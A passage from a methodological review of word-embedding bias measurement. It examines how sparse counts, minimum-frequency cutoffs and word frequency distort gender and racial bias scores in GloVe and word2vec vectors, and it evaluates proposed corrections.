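(x − y)ᵀΣ(w)(x − y) + wᵀΣ(x)w + wᵀΣ(y)w

The last two terms are usually small for anchors as common as "she" and "he", but they can be large when the anchors are uncommon surnames. For more complicated scores, one can draw many sets of vectors from the estimated distributions and recalculate the score each time.

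### What error bars did to bias comparisons

Vallebueno and colleagues applied the method to 300-dimensional vectors trained on twentieth-century American texts and repeated three WEAT comparisons. The effect size was largest for the association of men's and women's names with career and family. The other two comparisons measured the association of male and female terms with mathematics and the arts, and with science and the arts. When they took the error bars into account, the career effect was significantly larger than the mathematics effect (p < 0.001) but not significantly larger than the science effect (p = 0.11), a distinction that the effect sizes alone would not have shown.

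Vallebueno and colleagues also tested a measure of anti-Asian bias that Nikhil Garg and colleagues had used in 2018. It compares how similar 20 words for outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre", are to Asian surnames and to white surnames. Garg and colleagues had reported a trend over time, but Vallebueno and colleagues found no significant trend when they scored each decade separately with error bars. These data are therefore weak evidence of a change in attitudes, though a real change could have been missed because a single decade contains less text and gives wider intervals.

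GloVe-V's intervals cover only the error from sparse counts. They leave out uncertainty in the neighbour vectors and constants, as well as the effects of using different training settings or documents. They also apply to the word vector alone, whereas the original GloVe program adds the word's neighbour vector to it. Calculating the intervals requires the co-occurrence table, which a file of finished vectors doesn't include.

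There is no equally practical version for SGNS. Vallebueno and colleagues tried a method that learns a probability distribution for each SGNS vector, but for rare words the estimated spread hardly moved from its starting value. *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation* (2024) argues that single-number measures of bias create false confidence, and fits a statistical model to the scores of words in existing embeddings. The model can estimate how much scores vary among the words in a list, but not how much of that variation comes from sparse counts.

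### What minimum counts leave out

Researchers usually drop every word that occurs fewer than a chosen number of times. Wilson and Schakel set the minimum at 128, which kept about 81,000 of some two million distinct words in their Wikipedia text. The other 96% made up less than 4% of the running text. Many were codes or fragments such as "isa220" and "gxgr", but they also included "abertillery", a Welsh town, and "kidjo", a surname.

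Published vectors have similar limits. The Wikipedia corpus that Oyama and colleagues used had 6.45 million distinct words in 2.4 billion words of text, but only 1.1 million occurred ten times or more. One set of GloVe vectors that Stanford NLP distributes covers only 400,000 distinct words, although its training text had 6 billion words.

The same minimum count can remove far more of one group's names than another's. If a newspaper mentions one group twenty times as often as another, two surnames that are equally common within their groups might appear 400 times and 20 times. A minimum of 100 would keep only the first group's surname.

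The names left after rare ones are dropped may also be unrepresentative. Vallebueno and colleagues added more than 1,300 surnames from immigration records of 1910 to 1940 to two existing lists of Asian surnames. More frequent surnames had higher anti-Asian bias scores, so using only the most frequent ones overstated the bias for the full list. A likely reason is that the most frequent names often belonged to historical figures such as Gandhi and Mao. In this case, dropping rare names would have reduced random error but introduced systematic error.

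Keeping the rare names and reporting an interval avoids that trade-off. Averaging also helps, because the mean of 50 independent, equally uncertain scores has a fiftieth of the variance of a single score. With a small corpus, reducing the number of dimensions lets GloVe-V cover more words. FastText can produce a vector for a surname that isn't in the corpus, but it builds that vector from the spelling, which is no evidence of how the text treats people with that name.

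## Does word frequency push scores in one direction?

Word frequency pushes the scores of whole groups of words in the same direction, at least when the scores are based on cosines, so averaging over more words doesn't remove the error. Common words tend to get more male scores, even in a text where no word has any association with gender. Sparse data also causes errors in rare words' scores, but those can go in either direction.

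### Common words lean toward men

*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* first examined published GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news, and published SGNS vectors trained on Google News. The researchers scored each word by the difference between its cosine similarity to eight women's words and to eight men's words, then grouped the words by frequency. In GloVe, roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned toward men on average, and rarer words leaned toward women. In SGNS, the 100 most common words leaned strongly toward men, and rarer words leaned slightly toward women.

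They then trained their own vectors on 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia from April 2021, keeping the 222,144 words that occurred at least 100 times. Frequent words again leaned toward men with both methods, and rare words leaned toward women with GloVe.

The study measured each group's lean as an effect size, the mean score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an effect size of 0.8, which researchers usually call large, means about 79% of the words are on the same side of zero. As with WEAT, a large effect size doesn't mean the scores are large.

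The pattern could come from Wikipedia's text, if its writers use common words in contexts similar to those of words for men. It could also come from how the vectors are trained.

### A text with no associations

To separate the two explanations, the researchers made five copies of Wikipedia with all the words in random order. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency the same but removes its usual neighbours. A word with 200,000 neighbours in a shuffled copy would appear next to "he" about 1,400 times and "she" about 400 times, because "he" is more than three times as common. But the word makes up the same share of each pronoun's neighbours, so it is unbiased.

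The researchers trained new vectors on each copy and averaged each word's five scores. Using several copies matters because all the target words share the same anchors, so if "she" got an odd vector by chance in one copy, all that copy's scores would shift together.

The lean toward men remained, and it grew with frequency for both SGNS and GloVe. Effect sizes were large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. Only about 5% of the vocabulary is that common, but those words include many of the everyday ones people want to score. Rare words still leaned toward women with GloVe, but slightly toward men with SGNS.

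The suggested cause is that the men's anchor words are more common than the women's. These are their counts in Wikipedia, in thousands:

| Women's words | Count | Men's words | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 3,518 | he | 11,815 |
| her | 3,720 | him | 1,812 |
| hers | 6 | his | 9,603 |
| daughter | 294 | son | 542 |
| woman | 237 | man | 444 |
| sister | 180 | brother | 288 |
| female | 282 | male | 181 |
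| girl | 142 | boy | 124 |

In total, the men's words occur about three times as often as the women's, but the gap varies widely between pairs. "Female" and "girl" are more common than "male" and "boy", while "his" is about 1,700 times as common as "hers". The average weights every anchor equally, so "hers" counts as much as "she". The shuffled scores don't show which of these gaps matters most.

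Ethayarajh and colleagues' proof that WEAT needs equally frequent anchors can't explain this result, although it also predicts a problem here. The proof assumes that every word is equally likely to appear near another copy of itself, which isn't true of shuffled text.

### How frequency gets into the vectors

In a second study, largely the same team (Valentini and colleagues) looked for the cause in the similarities between words. They grouped words by frequency and calculated the average cosine of 500 random pairs for each combination of groups. In shuffled text, common words were highly similar to one another in SGNS, GloVe and FastText, although the averages should all have been equal.

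In GloVe vectors trained on the original Wikipedia, words of similar frequency, including rare ones, also tended to have similar vectors. That would explain why rare words score closer to the women's anchor words with GloVe in particular, since those anchors are mostly rarer than the men's.

The researchers also rescaled the vectors to length 1 and applied PCA. The first two components tracked word frequency in ordinary Wikipedia, and even more clearly in shuffled Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that a common word in shuffled text has so many random neighbours that little except its frequency distinguishes its vector. A rare word has only a few, so its vector is noisier. In SGNS, the frequency pattern became more prominent as training went on, so longer training is unlikely to remove it.

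In a small example of how this can produce a gender lean, each vector has two coordinates. The first runs from rare (−1) to common (1), and the second from men (−1) to women (1). If she = (0.8, 0.5) and he = (0.9, −0.5), then she − he = (−0.1, 1), which is mostly gender but includes a little frequency.

| Word | Vector | Dot product with she − he |
|---|---|---|
| common, no gender | (1, 0) | −0.1 |
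| rare, no gender | (−1, 0) | 0.1 |
| common, female | (1, 0.6) | 0.5 |

Frequency alone makes the first two words lean in opposite directions. The third stays clearly on the women's side, so an error of this size matters most for words with only a weak gender association. Shuffling removes the gender coordinate, so the remaining difference comes only from frequency.

Valentini and colleagues repeated the similarity test on shuffled text with 78 combinations of training settings (6 for GloVe and 36 each for SGNS and FastText). They varied the window size and whether to add each word's neighbour vector to its word vector. For SGNS and FastText, they also varied the number of random words per real neighbour and how the program draws them. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations, and no setting consistently weakened the dependence for cosines. It persisted when the program drew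 random words in exact proportion to their frequency, so word2vec's usual practice of raising frequencies to the power of 0.75 isn't the cause. These runs measured the similarity of random word pairs, so a gender score could still vary more between settings.

### Thinning out "he"

Shuffled text has no real word associations for the vectors to represent, so frequency may affect the vectors more than it would in ordinary text. Valentini and colleagues dealt with this by changing the frequency of one anchor word in ordinary Wikipedia text.

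One experiment used only "she" and "he" as anchors and randomly deleted sentences containing "he". This cut the count of "he" from 11.8 million to one million, then 100,000, then 10,000, while "she" lost only a few percent of its occurrences. A random sample of the sentences with "he" has roughly the same mix of neighbouring words as the full set. "War" therefore makes up about the same share of those neighbours, and its gender score should stay about the same too.

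The researchers scored 4,384 English words from the Glasgow Norms, a list that people had rated for how feminine or masculine each word seems. As "he" became rarer, the average scores moved as follows:

| Method | Common target words | Rare target words |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS | toward women | little change |
| FastText | toward women | toward women |
| GloVe | toward women | toward men |

With FastText, all the words leaned toward women once "he" was rare enough. With GloVe, common words moved toward "she", which was now the more common pronoun, and rare words moved toward "he". "War" and "battle" could then score as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". The change affected words that are gendered by definition, such as "daughter" and "grandpa", in the same way as stereotyped ones. Sampling error wouldn't normally move the averages of large groups so consistently,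 though it could account for some of the change in a single rare word.

The reversals in GloVe show what can happen, but they probably exaggerate the problem for pronouns in ordinary text. At the final step, "she" was about 330 times as common as "he", whereas in the original Wikipedia "he" is 3.4 times as common as "she". Gaps as large as 330 to 1 do occur between other anchors, such as "his" and "hers", and are plausible between the names of a majority and a small minority.

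When the researchers made "she" less frequent instead, GloVe again shifted common words toward the more common pronoun and rare words toward the rarer one. For common words, SGNS also behaved as before, but FastText did not, and the researchers had no explanation for the difference.

They also ran the experiment on ethnicity, with "african" and "european" as anchors, and on wealth, with "rich" and "poor". They varied the counts of "european" and "poor" from 10,000 to a million, duplicating sentences where they needed more. In each frequency group, the scores moved much as the gender scores had. This is good evidence that frequency is the cause, because the three pairs of anchors have little else in common.

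### Is there a masculine default?

Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, read the same lean in common words as a fact about society. They scored words in GloVe and FastText vectors trained on hundreds of billions of words from the web, using the same sixteen anchors as the shuffling study. These are the percentages of words that leaned toward men:

| Most frequent words | GloVe | FastText |
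|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

They call the 77% figure direct evidence of a masculine default in everyday English, meaning that writers treat men as the standard case and women as the exception.

A lean toward men that grows with frequency appears even in shuffled text, which has no associations, so the percentages alone can't establish a masculine default. Caliskan and colleagues also found that 62% of 965 words related to big technology companies leaned toward men, but this is less than the 65% for the 10,000 most common words of all kinds in GloVe. One would need to compare the technology words with other words of similar frequency.

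They also suggest that the lower percentages in FastText may show that the representation of women improved between 2014 and 2017, the years when the two sets of web text were collected. But the two sets of vectors also came from different training methods, and among the 100,000 most common words, FastText had slightly more words on the men's side than GloVe did.

Other findings in the same paper are harder to attribute to frequency. Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent words clearly associated with women and the 1,000 most frequent clearly associated with men, then grouped each set by similarity. The women's groups included cooking, fashion and sexual content, while the men's included engineering, sport and war. Frequency might shift the scores of words like "teaspoon" or "circuit" slightly, but it doesn't explain why kitchen words are associated with women and electronics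 words with men.

There is separate evidence for a masculine default. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, used FastText vectors trained on more than 630 billion words. They found that 30 words for people in general, such as "person" and "humanity", were more similar to words for men than to words for women, with an effect size of 0.47. The effect was smaller, at 0.29, for 538 words that describe people's traits.

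Bailey and colleagues considered frequency as an explanation and rejected it. The men's words they used were not significantly more common than the women's words, which helps their case, although a test on 74 words could miss a real difference. They also argue that even if women's words were rarer, and their vectors therefore noisier, the noise would have to be directional to produce the result. This argument is weak because the shuffled corpora show that this kind of error can be directional.

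A stronger point in their favor is that women's words were more similar to traits stereotyped as female than to traits stereotyped as male, while men's words were about equally similar to both. If frequency merely shifted all the traits toward men, it would not produce the difference for women's words. Frequency could explain that difference only if the two lists of traits also differed in how common their words are.

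Shuffling therefore shows that a majority of male-leaning common words isn't enough to establish a masculine default. Such a default could still exist, since real associations might add to the artefact. The greater frequency of "he" is an imbalance in how much people write about men, but it can be measured by counting words.

Training vectors on a shuffled copy of the same web text would show how much of the 77% remains. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, made this kind of comparison for other properties, using part of Wikipedia and three shuffled copies. Quigley first compared each property with its value in random vectors that had the same overall spread. Embeddings occupy fewer dimensions locally than these random vectors, and at most 13% of that difference remained after shuffling, so the difference depends mostly on which words occur together.

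Such percentages can be misleading, as a second property shows. This property is how much the neighbourhoods of nearby words overlap. Skip-gram vectors trained on shuffled text reproduced 91% of the extra overlap found with ordinary text. But the overlap in the shuffled vectors came from hubs, words that are close neighbours of very many others, and the ordinary vectors had few hubs. Quigley concludes that the source of the overlap in ordinary text is still unknown. Similarly, a lean of the same size in shuffled and ordinary text could have different causes. The thinning experiment is valuable because it changes frequency while leaving the real associations largely in place.

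### Rare names and racial bias

Word frequency can also create a false link between bias scores and people's attitudes when researchers compare places. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, for example, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and measured anti-Black bias in each area with WEAT. A higher score meant that names typical of Black Americans were closer to unpleasant words, and names typical of white Americans closer to pleasant ones.

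Many areas had too little text to train good vectors from scratch, so the researchers trained one model on about a million tweets from all the areas. They then continued training a separate copy for each area on 500,000 of that area's tweets. They used CBOW and averaged five runs.

The table shows how strongly the WEAT scores were associated with five other measures. The standard controls included poverty, education and population density. The last column controls only for the share of test names in an area's tweets that were Black names. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

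| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Share of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 |

In the first column, areas with higher anti-Black scores had more implicit and explicit bias, but less racial resentment and less opposition to affirmative action. This is suspicious because a good measure of hostility should be related to all of these attitudes in the same direction. Once the researchers controlled for the share of Black names, none of the five associations was significant.

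Van Loon and colleagues explain this by noting that people use positive words more often than negative ones. If an embedding puts words of similar frequency near each other, rare names will end up closer to unpleasant words. Black names appear less often in tweets from areas where fewer Black people live, so those areas get higher anti-Black scores even if people there are no more hostile when they write about Black people.

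They call the measured bias a complete methodological artefact, but their data don't fully support this. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 with either set of controls, so it lost significance without shrinking. For explicit bias, the coefficient falls from 0.23 to 0.10, which might be significant in a study of more areas. The share of Black names also reflects the size of the Black population, which could itself affect attitudes, so controlling for that share may remove some real differences.

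They also didn't vary the frequency of the names to see whether the scores would change. The "african" and "european" experiment did something similar with other words and training methods, which makes their explanation plausible. But Vallebueno and colleagues found that more frequent Asian surnames had higher bias scores in GloVe vectors, so researchers should check the direction of the error in their own data.

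### Does the unnormalised projection have the same problem?

Both studies by Valentini's team measured bias with differences of cosines. Their findings also apply directly to the cosine between a word and the concept direction, if the anchors have been rescaled to length 1. The two scores then differ only by a constant factor. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation cancels that factor, so the effect sizes would be identical.

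No published study appears to have applied the shuffled-corpus test to the unnormalised projection score, which keeps the original vector lengths. In the closest check, Valentini and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with a measure based on the straight-line distance between vectors, and similarity still depended on frequency in both ordinary and shuffled text. The cosine formula is therefore not the only cause, but the result may not apply to projection scores, which don't measure the distance between two words.

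Keeping the target word's original length never changes a score's sign, so it can't remove the lean by itself. Keeping the anchors' original lengths can change the sign, so it could weaken, strengthen or reverse the lean.

The unnormalised score, w · (she − he), has an advantage in theory, but the same theory made a wrong prediction about the difference of cosines. In the ideal embedding, the unnormalised score is proportional to the log of p(w|she) / p(w|he). Shuffling the text makes those two probabilities equal apart from chance, so the score should be zero for every word, however common the anchors are. The theory also predicts that the difference of cosines is zero in shuffled text, because all the word vectors would be identical, but it was not zero.

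Anyone who runs the missing test must also decide how to handle the length of the concept direction. In the ideal embedding of a shuffled text, "she" and "he" have the same vector, so the distance between them is zero and the projection score is zero divided by zero. In a real training run the distance would be small but not zero, and dividing by it would magnify any remaining effects of frequency and noise. In the earlier two-coordinate example, removing gender leaves she − he = (−0.1, 0). The common word has a dot product of only −0.1 with this difference, but its projection score is −1. It would be safer to report the dot product before dividing, or to divide by the distance between the anchors in the original text's embedding.

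## Can the effect of frequency be removed?

On present evidence, the effect of frequency can be only partly removed. Counting which words occur together, without training any vectors, avoids most of the effect but gives noisy scores for rare words. Researchers have also proposed correcting the embedding by balancing the anchors, removing directions that encode frequency, or rescaling the space. No one appears to have tested these corrections in the most direct way, by applying them to vectors from a shuffled corpus and checking that common words no longer lean toward men.

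### Balancing the anchors

Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing two anchor sets with similar average frequencies. Frequency should then change a target word's similarity to both sets by about the same amount, so subtracting one similarity from the other would cancel the effect.

Among the sixteen usual gender words, the men's words are about three times as common in Wikipedia as the women's. The averages are closer, at 220,000 occurrences for the women's words and 250,000 for the men's, if we keep only "female", "girl" and "woman" and their counterparts "male", "boy" and "man". But this drops "she" and "he", which sorted gendered words more accurately than "female" and "male" in Bolukbasi and colleagues' test.

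Giving the two anchor sets the same average frequency may not be enough either. A set with one anchor at 1,000 occurrences and one at 99,000 has the same average as a set with two anchors at 50,000. GloVe tends to give words of similar frequency similar vectors, so the two sets would still be close to different target words. Matching the anchors one by one is safer, and it is easier with first names than with pronouns because there are more names to choose from. A researcher who compares decades or regions also has to check the match in each corpus.

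The other suggestion is to copy documents at random until the anchors are equally common. "She" would need about 3.4 times its present count to match "he". Valentini and colleagues point out that this becomes difficult with several anchors. Making "hers" as common as "his" would require repeating each sentence containing "hers" about 1,700 times, which would also repeat every other word in those sentences. Copies also add no evidence, so any margin of error should be calculated from the original counts.

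Valentini and colleagues suggest both ideas but did not test them as corrections. Their experiments with "he", "european" and "poor" show that scores change when an anchor's frequency changes, but not that the scores are correct when the frequencies are equal.

### Removing the leading components

Copying sentences can also show how frequency affects the concept direction. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained GloVe on a billion words of English, then trained it again after duplicating the sentences that contain "boy". The length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". The angle between the "boy"–"girl" vector and those of the other pairs also changed noticeably. They report no repeat runs on the unaltered text, so some of this could be ordinary variation between runs.

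Wang and colleagues' remedy builds on a simpler one. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the vectors in every embedding they tested share a large common part, and that the first two principal components of what remains are visibly related to word frequency. They remove both as follows:

1. Subtract the average of all word vectors from each vector.
2. Apply PCA to the whole vocabulary.
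3. Subtract each vector's projection onto the first D components. A good rule of thumb is to set D to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, or 3 for vectors of 300 numbers.

The effect on a bias score is easy to work out. Let x and y be the vectors for "she" and "he", and u a component of length 1. Removing u changes the score w · (x − y) to

w · (x − y) − (w · u) × [u · (x − y)]

The correction is the target word's position on the component multiplied by the gap between the anchors on it. If the anchors have the same position on the component, the correction is zero, so matching the anchors and removing the component both eliminate the same term. In the earlier two-coordinate example, she − he was (−0.1, 1), with frequency as the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate gives both genderless words a score of zero and raises the common female word from 0.5 to 0.6. Unless the score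 uses cosines, subtracting the average vector shifts every word's score by the same amount and doesn't change their order.

This works only to the extent that the removed components contain all the frequency information and nothing else. Mu and Viswanath tested whether it improved the vectors in general, using published word2vec and GloVe embeddings. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity rose in 13 of 14 comparisons. The largest gain was for GloVe on a set of rare words, where the rank correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.52. So removing a few components seems to do little harm to meaning, but these tests don't show whether a gender score still depends on frequency.

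Kresin and colleagues report a drawback, since words' nearest neighbours changed more as they removed more components. However, these were components of the differences between gender pairs, not the leading components of the whole vocabulary. Vectors also moved further from their original positions with each removal, but this is bound to happen because each one adds to the distance.

#### Double-Hard Debias

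Wang and colleagues first remove one component from the word vectors, then remove the gender direction using Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. They choose the component by running Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test on the 500 words that lean most toward each gender, once with each candidate removed. They pick the candidate whose removal makes the clusters match the words' original leanings least well. This was the second component in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and the eighth in word2vec.

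The table gives their GloVe results. The coreference rows come from a program that decides which noun a pronoun refers to. They show how much better it does, in percentage points, on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them.

| Test | Original | Gender direction removed | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| WEAT effect size, career and family | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
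| WEAT effect size, science and arts | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Coreference gap, first sentence type | 29.0 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Coreference gap, second sentence type | 15.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Analogies solved | 70.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% |

The extra step helps with clustering and coreference but makes almost no difference to WEAT. Removing the gender direction from every word, including words such as "queen", already brought the first coreference gap down to 10.4, so the extra step may contribute less than it appears to from the table. Performance on analogies drops only slightly, but on one of four tests of sorting words into categories, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 46.7%.

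The way Wang and colleagues choose the component is a serious problem for measurement. They call it a frequency direction, but the procedure doesn't use word frequency. It selects the component whose removal best hides gender, and among the thousand most gendered words, that component could well carry gender information. This may not matter to someone who wants a less biased system, but someone who wants to know how biased a text is would be choosing the correction that makes the bias look smallest.

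A researcher could instead pick the component that correlates most strongly with log frequency, without looking at the bias scores. *FRAGE* (2018) also uses frequency explicitly, but during training. A second model is trained to tell common words from rare ones by their vectors, while the embedding is trained to prevent this. Van Loon and colleagues recommend this kind of method for WEAT but did not try it.

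### Whitening

Whitening rescales the whole space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. The version called ZCA does this while moving the vectors as little as possible. With μ as the average vector and Σ as the covariance matrix of the vocabulary, it replaces each vector w with

z = Σ^(−1/2) (w − μ)

This amounts to dividing each vector's coordinate along every principal component by that component's standard deviation, which shrinks components with a large spread and enlarges those with a small one.

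Suppose that in the two-coordinate example the frequency and gender coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.2 across the vocabulary. Before whitening, frequency contributes −0.1 to the score of the common female word and gender contributes 0.6, a ratio of one to six. Whitening divides both the word and the anchor difference by these standard deviations, so the contributions become −0.16 and 15, or about one to 96. Frequency still affects the score, but much less. Whitening also magnifies any other direction in which the vectors barely vary, and some of those may contain little except noise.

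In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) tested how ZCA whitening affects bias scores. Anisotropy means that vectors bunch together in some directions, so even unrelated words have high cosines. The study ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Two were static embeddings (GloVe with 100 dimensions and word2vec with 300), and five were contextual models such as BERT and GPT-2.

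After whitening, 12 of the 70 results were no longer significant, 10 had become significant, and the other 48 kept their status. The largest changes were in GPT-2, where random pairs of vectors had an average cosine of 0.997. Before whitening, GPT-2's vectors associated weapons more strongly than musical instruments with pleasant words (an effect size of −0.87). Afterwards, the association was stronger for musical instruments, as expected, with an effect size of 1.05.

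Static embeddings were initially less distorted, with average cosines of 0.19 in GloVe and 0.06 in word2vec. Only four of their twenty results lost significance, and none gained it. The association of white and Black names with pleasant and unpleasant words fell from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe on the largest of three such tests. The association of men's and women's names with career and family hardly changed, from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec.

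The drop for Black names could mean that whitening removed an effect of the names' rarity, which van Loon and colleagues had blamed, but it could equally mean that whitening weakened a real association. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it never measured or varied word frequency. Ono and colleagues argue that whitened scores are more trustworthy because whitened cosines agree better with human similarity ratings. On one benchmark, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.59 for GloVe but fell from 0.69 to 0.66 for word2vec. They didn't compare the bias scores themselves with human associations, or check how much the results depend on the text used to estimate Σ. They recommend reporting the scores both with and without whitening, which is sensible while nobody knows which scores are closer to the truth.

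The usual way to calculate μ and Σ counts every word in the vocabulary once, so the average is mostly an average of rare words. Yokoi and colleagues weight each word by its frequency instead. On a test of sentence similarity, this raised GloVe's score from 46.2 to 66.9, compared with 52.2 for ordinary whitening and 54.3 for Mu and Viswanath's method. But the weighted version makes rare, informative words stand out by giving them longer vectors. Vectors that are better for comparing sentences can still depend on frequency, and so would a projection score that keeps their lengths. Yokoi and colleagues did not test bias scores.

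### Counting instead of training

The remaining way to avoid the problem is to leave vectors out and use the log ratio that Valentini and colleagues calculated straight from the text. It is the difference between two PMI values, in which the target's own frequency cancels:

PMI(w, A) − PMI(w, B) = log [p(w|A) / p(w)] − log [p(w|B) / p(w)] = log [p(w|A) / p(w|B)]

The anchors' frequency doesn't affect it either, as these invented counts illustrate:

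| | "engineer" nearby | All neighbours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's words | 60 | 800,000 | 0.0075% |
| Men's words | 450 | 2,400,000 | 0.01875% |

The ratio of the shares is 0.4, so the score is log 0.4, or −0.92, a lean toward men. "Engineer" appears near men's words 7.5 times as often as near women's words, but a factor of three comes from the men's words being more common, which the score excludes.

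The earlier formula for the standard error treats this ratio as an odds ratio. The two are nearly equal because a target word is a tiny fraction of all neighbours. Here the formula gives √(1/60 + 1/450), or 0.14. The 95% interval for the score runs from −1.19 to −0.65, so "engineer" is between 0.31 and 0.52 times as likely near women's words as near men's. If the corpus had twice as much text about men with the same mix of words, the score would stay at −0.92 and the standard error would fall only to 0.13, because most of the uncertainty comes from the count of 60 near women's words.

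Researchers can also use the interval to give precise scores more weight. When Valentini and colleagues did this, the scores' correlation with the share of women in American occupations rose from 0.69 to 0.79, but for first names used by both sexes, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.75.

*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* tested this score in the same way as SGNS and GloVe. In ordinary Wikipedia, no frequency group leaned strongly toward either gender on average. In the five shuffled copies, the average score was roughly constant from rare words to common ones. These results are much better than those for SGNS and GloVe, but every group still leaned slightly toward men in both the ordinary and the shuffled text.

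The suggested reason for this lean is that the score is still affected by the greater frequency of men's words. Words that never appear near an anchor could be one cause. The log of zero is undefined, so the researchers used a smoothing constant of 0.01. Suppose we would expect a rare word to appear by chance once near women's words and three times near men's. There is then about a 37% chance that it never appears near women's words, but only a 5% chance that it never appears near men's. If it appears zero times near women's words and three times near men's, adding 0.01 to each count gives a score of −4.6, as if the word were a hundred times less likely near women's words. Adding 0.5 gives −0.85. Such words would pull the average toward men, by an amount that depends on an arbitrary constant. This can't explain the lean of common words, though, because their counts are large.

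The spread of scores was also wider for rarer words, so for words with very few co-occurrences it is better to report an interval or leave them out than to rank them. The score also misses indirect associations unless the researcher adds more anchor words. The first-order score of Rekabsaz and colleagues is a compromise. It estimates direct associations from trained vectors, so it has no zeros to fill, but it would need its own test on shuffled text.

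### Comparing words of similar frequency

If common words tend to lean toward men, a researcher could compare a word's score with the scores of similarly common words. The researcher would take all words between half and twice as frequent as the target, subtract their mean score from the target's score, and divide by their standard deviation. Suppose two words both score −0.06. For the first, the comparison words average −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so it is only 0.25 standard deviations below their mean, which is ordinary. For the second, they average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so it is 2 standard deviations below their mean, which is unusual.

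This correction is only a proposal for bias scores, and there appears to be no published validation of it. A similar correction has been used in research on how words change meaning. In *Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings*, Card (2023) hid each word in old and modern texts, used BERT to generate replacements, and measured how much the replacements differed between periods. The raw scores depended strongly on frequency, so Card compared each word with others within a factor of two of its frequency and replaced its score with the percentage of them whose raw scores were no higher.

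On five sets of human-rated words, the corrected scores had an average correlation of 0.50 with the ratings, compared with 0.48 for a method based on static vectors. They did better on English and Latin and worse on German and Swedish. This compares whole methods, so it doesn't show how much the frequency correction added. In one case the correction may have hidden a real change. "Ounce" once covered a wider range of quantities than it does now, and human raters ranked it 11th of 37 English words for change. Its corrected score ranked it last, because its measured change was smaller than is typical for words of similar frequency.

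As a related safeguard, *Where New Words Are Born* (2020) paired each newly coined word with an established word of similar frequency and length before comparing their neighbourhoods.

The other possible baseline is the word's own average score across several embeddings trained on shuffled copies of the corpus, which would be subtracted from its score in the real text. This method is also unvalidated, and it may overcorrect, because frequency shapes the vectors more strongly in shuffled text than in ordinary text.

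Researchers on semantic change have used randomised text more cautiously, to check general findings rather than adjust individual scores. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) describes how Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) tested three proposed laws of meaning change and found that all three also appeared in a shuffled corpus. *Word Embeddings* (2020) argues that averaging over several training runs separates the real corpus from the randomised one more clearly, so anyone who uses a shuffled baseline should average over several runs on both corpora.

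*Communicative need modulates competition in language change* (2020) uses a method that would be a good test for any of these corrections. In a copy of a corpus, the researchers renamed a random sample of a word's occurrences, which created a second word with the same meaning and a different frequency. They used this to check measures of similarity. For bias, one could rename a tenth of the occurrences of "nurse" and see whether the two versions get the same corrected score, apart from random error. A correction should also preserve known differences, because a method that gave every word a score of zero would pass the renaming test.

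### When frequency and meaning are linked

Most of these corrections treat anything related to frequency as an error. Suppose common words in some text really do lean toward men by 0.02, and training adds a false lean of 0.03, so their average score is −0.05. Comparing each word with words of similar frequency removes the full 0.05, including the real lean. That would make the method useless for studying whether men are the default in everyday English, which is a claim about common words as a group. It could still show which common words lean more than others.

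Removing a component carries the same risk. Many of the most common words are grammatical words, while rare words are often names or technical terms. A component that follows frequency will therefore also separate types of word, and probably subjects, so removing it also removes some of that information.

The study of anti-Black bias in tweets shows how hard it is to separate the effect of frequency from bias. Van Loon and colleagues found that the Black share of an area's population explained over half of the variation in how often Black names appeared there. When they controlled for population share, the WEAT scores were still significantly associated with implicit bias (0.12) and explicit bias (0.16). Both associations lost significance only when they controlled for name frequency. A regression can't distinguish between two explanations for this. The frequency control may have removed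 an error that the population control missed. But if people in some areas mention Black names less often because of their attitudes, it also removed part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

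## Does retraining with another random seed change the score?

Retraining on the same text with another random seed changes most words' scores only slightly. Changing which documents the text includes can change the scores much more, so a score that barely moves between seeds may still be imprecise.

### Where the randomness comes from

SGNS starts with random vectors, draws random words as negative examples, and usually skips some occurrences of very common words at random. It also updates the vectors as it goes through the text, so the order of the text affects the result. GloVe counts all the co-occurrences before fitting the vectors, so the order of the documents doesn't matter, but its vectors still start at random.

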